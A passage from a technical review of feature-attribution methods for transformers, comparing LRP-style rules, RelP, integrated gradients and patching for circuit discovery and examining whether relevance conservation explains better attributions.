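For the direct reading, the LN-rule accounts for the entire difference between RelP and the plain gradient. For the GELU, the LN-rule nearly doubles the estimate, which puts RelP farther from the actual change than the plain gradient. The GELU levels off for negative inputs, so the actual change is only half as large as a linear approximation would predict. The plain gradient also misses half of the change at the normalization layer, and this underestimate happens to cancel the overestimate at the GELU.

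In a transformer, the residual stream carries information to the logits both directly and through later MLPs. The correlations suggest that the direct route dominates in this task, or at least that the cancellation is unreliable. The exact split is unknown, but two more backward passes per prompt, each with one of the rules switched off, would determine it.

### Circuits of features and neurons

Researchers often patch in order to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behavior on its own. One ranks the components by their scores, keeps the top ones and sets all others to their average activation. With $f(C)$ for the output of the circuit, $f(M)$ for that of the full model and $f(\varnothing)$ for that of a model with every component averaged out, the circuit's faithfulness is

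$$\frac{f(C) - f(\varnothing)}{f(M) - f(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same ratio for the components outside the circuit, and should be 0. The procedure is a form of pruning. *RelP* cites earlier work in which Hatefi and colleagues used LRP scores to prune language models, to compress them and to find circuits.

*RelP* compares its method with integrated gradients for finding subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. The circuits' components are features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The researchers used 300 sentences to find circuits and 100 others to evaluate them. RelP needed only one backward pass, and its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps between the original and patched activations. RelP's circuits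 were somewhat more faithful than those from integrated gradients when the components were neurons, and also when the researchers removed the parts of the attention and MLP outputs that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual conclusion that neurons are a poor unit for circuits. They point out that earlier work counted the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. They instead used the activations just before the MLP's last linear map, where each coordinate has its own nonlinearity. On Llama 3.1 8B, this made agreement circuits about 100 times smaller.

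Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights, normalization scales and SiLU gates and applied the half rule, so their results concern the complete rule set. For autoencoder features of the residual stream, however, RelP was no better than integrated gradients.

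RelP can also score neurons without the second prompt, using each neuron's activation times its coefficient, which is ordinary LRP relevance. This is useful because most text has no natural counterpart with one word changed. RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients in this setting.

The same coefficients also score edges, meaning the influence of one neuron on another. Among the top 1,000 neurons, about 100,000 edges were enough for a faithfulness above 80%. The best results came from blocking the gradient at the MLPs between the two neurons, which leaves only the direct influence.

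Arora and colleagues tested RelP on less artificial questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5% of the summed top five logits, a threshold that makes sense only if relevance is on the scale of the logits. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model named capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Because the neurons were selected by hand, these results show that RelP can find neurons that affect the answer, but they don't measure how often its top neurons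 matter.

### A syntactic circuit in Pythia-1B

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP only to propose neurons, then checks them by intervention. It measures two effects on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when a circuit's activations are set to their averages. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves toward the other verb form when the circuit's activations are taken from the sentence with "keys".

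Their final circuit in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one attention head. It scored 78% for necessity and 83% for sufficiency. The head and all the MLPs in the part of the network they examined scored 83% and 88%, but with about 6,000 times as many neurons. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the circuit scored 73% for necessity and 82% for sufficiency. It failed when an adverb came before the verb.

The researchers manually added a few neurons that another method had found, so RelP alone did not identify the whole circuit. But all 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients with eight steps, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50. Scoring neurons by activation rather than by the difference between two prompts left the top 50 in the same order.

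Yao and colleagues' decision to block the gradient through all other MLPs mattered more. It gives a neuron credit only for what reaches the output through attention and the residual stream. Letting relevance pass through later MLPs kept 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024, so the definition of a contribution affects the selection of weaker neurons much more than that of the strongest.

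RelP took about 40 seconds on one GPU to score all 131,072 of the model's neurons at one position on 400 examples. A single intervention took one to two seconds, so testing the neurons one at a time would take at least 36 hours. Integrated gradients took about two minutes, which is slower than RelP but still practical for a model of this size.

The speed made it possible to follow the circuit through training. Reaching 50% necessity and sufficiency took 555 neurons at the subject early in training and 31 at the end, although the model's accuracy barely changed.

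### Attention heads and whole MLPs

RelP's advantage is much smaller for coarser components. Arora and colleagues also ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which looks for circuits among the connections between attention heads and MLPs. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B and measure how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
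|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on this benchmark, but its average is level with that of plain attribution patching, and they report only the best of several RelP variants. Attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient, probably does well here because patching an edge changes only one component's contribution to another's input, which is a small change compared with replacing a whole residual stream. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so estimates of the wrong size can still yield a good circuit.

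Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn the ranking of components. Their method gives each component a score, draws a random circuit size at every training step, and adjusts the scores so that a circuit of that size, made of the top-scoring components, preserves the model's answer. It leads the same benchmark's public leaderboard with an average of 5.6 (higher is better), against 1.95 for the runner-up.

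Comparing this learned ranking with those of older methods points to the same weakness on MLPs that *RelP* found. The poorer gradient methods rank attention heads similarly to the learned ranking but rank MLPs differently. AttnLRP, activation patching and other mask-learning methods all produce rankings close to the learned one. So on MLPs, a set of LRP rules gives similar results to methods that intervene on the model, while ordinary gradients do not. However, AttnLRP also changes the attention rules, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the MLP rules as *RelP*'s does.

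*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same calculation as LRP in a different way. The method sends the target token's unembedding vector backward through a linearized copy of the model, then scores each component by its dot product with the vector that arrives there. That vector serves as LRP's coefficients. The method freezes the normalization scales, replaces the slope of the gate with the ratio of output to input, and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP.

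Its main novelty is adjustable shares. In a gated MLP, the shares for the gate and the other factor add to one, so the half rule and the frozen gate are two settings of the same parameter. In attention, the shares for queries, keys and values also add to one. AttnLRP corresponds to shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 respectively, and freezing the attention weights corresponds to 0, 0 and 1.

Jantsch and colleagues tested token scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting embeddings to zero. They recorded the probability of the correct answer without the most important tokens and with only those tokens, and report the difference between the two areas:

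| Method | Factual completion | SQuAD v2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Best attention-based method | 19.57 | 72.40 | 11.89 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The method outperforms gradient × input by a large margin on all three datasets. The comparison includes no LRP method, so it supports the family of rules the method has in common with LRP but does not test whether the adjustable shares improve on AttnLRP's fixed ones.

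### Limits of patching as a standard

Most of this evidence comes from a few sentence templates. Indirect object identification and verb agreement each have one correct next token, and the two prompts differ only in a name or an ending. *RelP* lists free-form text and tasks without a known second prompt as open problems. The work on state capitals and Wikipedia sentences goes a little further, but the researchers still explain the choice of a single token.

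The name-swapping task may also make the LN-rule look more accurate than it is. Prompts with the same words in a different order probably produce residual streams of similar length, and a frozen scale is exact when the length doesn't change. If the second stream in the example were $(0, 10)$ instead of $(0, 5)$, patching would still lower $f$ by 2.83, because normalization removes the extra length, but the frozen scale would predict a drop of 4.24. A fairer test would include prompt pairs that differ in content.

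If a component has the same activation on both matched prompts, activation patching, attribution patching and RelP all give it a score of exactly zero. This automatic agreement can raise the correlations with activation patching, but it isn't evidence that attribution patching or RelP is accurate.

One advantage of activation patching over deleting tokens is that each replacement activation comes from an ordinary prompt. But it changes one component at a time, so it misses redundancy, as leave-one-out does. If two attention heads both copy the name "Leo" to the end of the prompt and either one is enough, patching each head alone has no effect.

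Benchmark results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, learned masks produce significantly better circuits than ranking components by patching them one at a time. So even an estimate that reproduced every patching effect perfectly would not be the best guide to which components a model needs together.

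## Is conservation the cause of better attributions?

LRP ranks tokens and components better than gradient × input in most tests on transformers, and its developers usually credit conservation. Ali and colleagues treat conservation as an axiom and present their rules as a way to restore it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The contributions of the inputs should add up to the output.
2. In a transformer, gradient × input scores do not add up to the output.
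3. LRP's rules restore the correct total.
4. LRP's attributions are therefore more faithful.

Gradient × input does not conserve relevance in transformers, because it doubles relevance at products and loses it at normalization. The rest of the argument is less certain.

### Adding up to the output

Achtibat and colleagues argue that conservation makes relevance meaningful because it puts every score on the scale of the output. This is a good reason to require conservation when the inputs contribute separately, as in a sum. When inputs are multiplied, however, the scores can't both add up to the output and match the effect of removing each input. Requiring them to add up is therefore a decision about what a score should mean, which no experiment on the model can settle.

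Agreement between methods doesn't establish whether conservation causes better attributions either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms, such as completeness and a zero score for inputs with no effect, tend to produce similar attributions, so methods that share them may agree for that reason alone.

Whether LRP conserves total relevance depends on whether the total includes relevance absorbed by constant terms. Achtibat and colleagues include it, treating the constant as another input. By that standard, gradient × input also conserves relevance, because it approximates each operation by its tangent, and the tangent, including its constant term, always equals the operation's value at the current point. For a product with output 5, the two factors receive 5 each and the constant receives −5. For RMSNorm, the constant receives almost all the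 relevance. Conservation can therefore distinguish good methods from bad ones only if the total excludes the constants' share, and AttnLRP's softmax rule then violates conservation.

### The weight of parallel paths

We can learn little about the inputs' ranking from a correct total, but conservation at each operation can change that ranking. Suppose a logit of 5 gets 3 from token A directly through the residual stream and 2 from token B through a gated MLP unit. Token B supplies both the gate and the value the gate multiplies.

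| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Product counted twice | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The same scores, rescaled | 2.14 | 2.86 | 5 |
| Conservation at the product | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Rescaling all the scores restores the total but leaves B ranked above A. If normalization has reversed the sign of the total, rescaling reverses the ranking. Only a correction applied at the product ranks A first.

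Conservation alone doesn't determine the attributions in this example. At the addition where the two routes meet, the 0-rule assigns a relevance of 3 to A's route and 2 to B's, but assigning 2.5 to each would also conserve relevance. If a third token supplied the gate, conservation would require only that its relevance and B's add up to 2.

The Mamba ablation by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues nearly isolates the effect of path weights. The half rule and the ordinary gradient differ only by a factor of two at every gate, and the half rule scored 15 to 17% higher. This is the best existing evidence that conservation helps. It doesn't show that one half is the best factor, because any factor below one would reduce the excess weight of paths through many gates.

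### Correct totals without faithful scores

Integrated gradients add up to the change in output from the reference, at least when the numerical approximation is good, yet they did much worse than LRP on LLaMA 2 and had almost no correlation with leave-one-out values in BERT. For some networks, the reason is simple. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and with a zero reference

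$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\,d\alpha = \frac1k\,x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrated gradients thus reduce to gradient × input divided by $k$. A linear attention layer without biases multiplies queries, keys and values, so $k = 3$. In a network like the digit classifiers of You and colleagues, dividing by three gives the correct total but doesn't change any ranking or the correlation with leave-one-out values, which was negative in their experiment.

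This suggests that completeness isn't sufficient for better attributions. It doesn't count against conservation at each operation, because integrated gradients don't guarantee that. But conservation at each operation isn't sufficient either. On LLaMA 2, the half rule did better than the frozen gate, although both conserve relevance, and using the identity rule to make the softmax conserve relevance produced only noise.

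Scores can also be good when some operations don't conserve relevance. AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax and at Mixtral's router, but it still beat the versions with frozen weights on both LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. *RelP* left the surplus in attention uncorrected in its experiments, and its scores matched the effects of patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small almost perfectly. Conservation may still help at particular operations, but stricter conservation doesn't always make attributions more faithful.

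### Freezing as the rival explanation

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating some factors as constants, which also removes the derivatives of those factors from the gradient. Their experiments always make both changes together. Perhaps attributions improve because the removed derivatives are unstable, and conservation is only a by-product of removing them.

Results from vision models support this explanation. On a vision transformer, the γ-rule, which damps noise, had more than twice the removal score of the ε-rule, although both rules conserve relevance except for what is absorbed by biases and the stabilizer. Achtibat and colleagues also note that the softmax causes gradient noise in vision transformers and that bypassing it reduces this noise.

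In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how fast the predictions of three convolutional networks fell. Several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation did too, although it discards negative gradients at every ReLU and does not conserve relevance.

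The evidence from language models is weaker. Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in their LRP attributions for language models, although they found gradient × input noisy there. Freezing more can also make attributions worse, as in Mamba, where freezing the gate lowered the scores below those of the ordinary gradient. The rival explanation can account for this only if the gate's derivative carries useful information while the derivatives inside normalization and GELU do not.

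For an activation function, the two explanations can't be told apart at all. If $g(0) = 0$, the frozen ratio is the average slope between zero and the current input:

$$\frac{g(x)}{x} = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha x)\,d\alpha .$$

GELU's slope rises from 0.5 at zero to 1.083 at $x = 1$, and its average over that interval is 0.841, the value of the frozen gate. The identity rule uses this average, which both conserves relevance and smooths the slope. Any other coefficient would break conservation at that neuron, so an experiment to separate the effects of conservation and smoothing must look at products or whole layers.

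### An experiment that would separate the two

Gated MLPs allow a clean comparison. One choice is whether the gate receives relevance or stays frozen. The other is whether the unit passes on its own relevance or twice that amount. With the identity rule for SiLU throughout, the unit from earlier with $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and an output of 5.28 gives four versions:

| | Correct total | Doubled total |
|---|---|---|
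| Gate and value receive relevance | 2.64 and 2.64 (half rule) | 5.28 and 5.28 (ordinary product gradient) |
| Only the value receives relevance | 0 and 5.28 (frozen gate) | 0 and 10.57 (untested) |

The Mamba ablation covers the other three versions. The LLaMA 2 ablation covers only the left column, so it provides no evidence about the effect of conservation.

The untested version freezes the gate but breaks conservation. With brackets for frozen factors, one can implement it as

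$$\hat y = c\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(g)]\,u + (1-c)\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u]$$

with $c = 2$. The output is unchanged for any $c$, but the gradient to $u$ is $c$ times as large. If doubling does the same damage with a frozen gate as without one, Mamba's SST-2 score should fall from 1.58 to about 1.32. If it barely changes, the correct total matters little once the gate is frozen.

Varying $c$ gives a sharper test. For the ordinary product, the corresponding formula is $\hat y = c\,y + (1-c)\,[y]$, which conserves relevance at $c = 1/2$. With a frozen gate, conservation requires $c = 1$. If conservation causes the improvement, the value of $c$ that gives the best attributions should move from $1/2$ to $1$ when the gate is frozen. If the benefit comes from damping long paths through the network, there is no reason to expect the best $c$ to be either value, and it may change with the model's depth.

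Plain MLPs need a different comparison because conservation fixes the rule for each GELU. One can instead control the total for the whole MLP, by multiplying all the relevance that it passes down by a common factor. For the two neurons with inputs 1 and −1, whose outputs add up to 0.683, the four versions are:

| | Total of 0.683 (correct) | Total of 1.167 (as with the gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen gates | 0.841 and −0.159 | 1.438 and −0.271 |
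| True slopes | 0.634 and 0.049 | 1.083 and 0.083 |

The slopes determine how the neurons compare with each other, and the total determines how much the MLP counts relative to the residual stream. The common factor becomes very large when the gradient's total is close to zero. Using one fixed factor per layer, estimated on separate prompts, would avoid this, but relevance would then be conserved only on average.

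The rules for attention and normalization should stay the same in all versions. One could also test the claim about instability directly by adding small perturbations to the embeddings and recording how much the coefficients change. If instability is the problem, the versions with the steadiest coefficients should be the most faithful, whatever their totals.

Removal curves and patching effects would show whether the ranking improves. Regressing the effect of removing each token on its relevance would test the size of the scores, provided the slope is reported as well as the correlation. Steerling-8B, the model by Madsen and colleagues trained to restore masked tokens, would be a useful addition because removing tokens would not produce inputs unfamiliar to it.

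### What a complete score can reveal

Even a method that conserves relevance perfectly can't answer every question about a model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the output behaves when that feature changes within some range, such as whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

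Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a reference distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone. For any such method and any way of reading the scores,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

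Specificity is the probability of correctly recognizing one of two behaviors, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognizing the other. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. With random guessing, the two add up to 1.

A complete attribution method can give an input the same score in two one-neuron networks even when a small increase in that input has opposite effects. At $x = 1$, both $\mathrm{GELU}(x)$ and $-5.30\,\mathrm{GELU}(-x)$ equal 0.841, and both are zero at $x = 0$. A complete method with a zero reference must therefore give $x$ a score of 0.841 in each. Yet at $x = 1$ the first function has a slope of 1.08 and the second has a slope of −0.44. The score is the exact effect of setting $x$ to zero, but it does not indicate the effect of a small increase. The gradient does, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

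LRP meets the theorem's assumptions only in part:

| Assumption | Does LRP meet it? |
|---|---|
| Scores depend only on the function, the input and the reference | No, they also depend on how the network computes the function |
| Completeness | Only if biases, stabilizers and constant terms absorb nothing |
| Linearity | Yes for the 0-rule if separate branches compute the functions, but not in general |
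| Some of the reference distribution lies outside the range of changes | Yes for small changes around a nonzero input, no if the range includes the zero reference |
| The models can combine any local behavior with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere | ReLU networks with biases can if the local behavior is piecewise linear, those without biases cannot |

For ReLU networks, the 0-rule never meets all of these conditions together. It is complete when the networks have no biases, but such networks are too limited for the theorem. Adding biases makes them flexible enough, but part of the relevance then goes to the biases, so the rule is no longer complete. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover LRP. However, the identity rule gives both of the GELU networks 0.841, which shows that the same limitation applies to LRP.

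The theorem also doesn't cover removal tests that set a token's embedding to the reference value of zero, because the reference then lies inside the range of changes. Scores that satisfy conservation may or may not predict the effects of such removals well.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at choosing whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output is sensitive to it. Gradients sometimes did better on tables, but all the methods were close to chance on images, so dropping completeness did not reliably help. The experiments did not include LRP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on changed inputs.

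The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. It does not show that these requirements conflict, and integrated gradients satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate it when they summarize it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, relies on the existence of different models that fit the data about equally well, so it has little bearing on explanations of one fixed language model.

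### Rules that ignore the later layers

A rule can conserve relevance perfectly and still lose track of which output it is explaining. Under the $z^+$-rule, a layer passes relevance down through a matrix of nonnegative shares, and conservation means that each column adds up to one. Suppose every layer sends 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and divides the second neuron's relevance 40% to 60%. Starting with one unit of relevance at either output gives:

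| Layers passed | Explaining the first output | Explaining the second output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.57 and 0.43 |

After five layers the two explanations agree to two decimals, and each still sums to exactly one. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that long products of nonnegative matrices generally converge in this way to a matrix whose output always has the same pattern and varies only in scale.

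They confirmed the effect on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with pairs of random vectors and measured how similar the results became at lower layers. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified backpropagation rule they tested except DeepLIFT and the 0-rule. DeepLIFT also converged when they stopped it from mixing positive and negative contributions.

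The converging rules also failed a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The check replaces a network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and a method passes if its explanation changes. Binder and colleagues dispute the use of this check for ranking methods. They prove that the usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps gives random noise the best results, so a method can score well because its heatmaps are noisy.

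They also argue that a good explanation should stay partly the same after the randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no random layer above them can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. They calculate that when the activations of two equally large groups of neurons differ by a factor of at least five, the weaker group has only about a 6% chance of contributing more under random weights. In a ResNet-34, randomizing one layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones because skip connections carried the signal past that layer, so it was correct that the LRP heatmap hardly changed.

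These are good reasons to use the check only as a yes-or-no test, as Binder and colleagues recommend. But they don't apply to the convergence result, because Sixt and colleagues varied the relevance vectors in an intact network. Neither random weights nor the measure of heatmap similarity can explain a cosine similarity of 0.99. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such methods are insensitive to the weights and argues that they show which input information a network used, rather than scoring the inputs. On that reading, the fact that their values sum to the logit has no clear meaning.

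The convergence proof doesn't apply to the ε-rule in language models. With a small ε, this rule is nearly the 0-rule, whose shares can be negative. Frozen attention weights are nonnegative, but the value and output matrices have entries of both signs. The proof is more relevant to attention rollout, which multiplies nonnegative attention matrices, and to the γ-rule with a very large γ. It may also help explain why the $z^+$-rule failed on Chefer and colleagues' vision transformer.

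Binder and colleagues' point about skip connections also applies to language models, because every block adds its output to the residual stream. If randomizing a single block barely changes the logit, the token scores should barely change either.

Both groups experimented only with image classifiers. A direct check for a language model would be to explain the logits of two different next tokens at the same position and compare the scores. Distinct scores would rule out the failure that Sixt and colleagues found, but they wouldn't show that the attributions are good. Gradient × input also avoids this failure in their analysis, yet it ranked LLaMA 2's tokens hardly better than chance.
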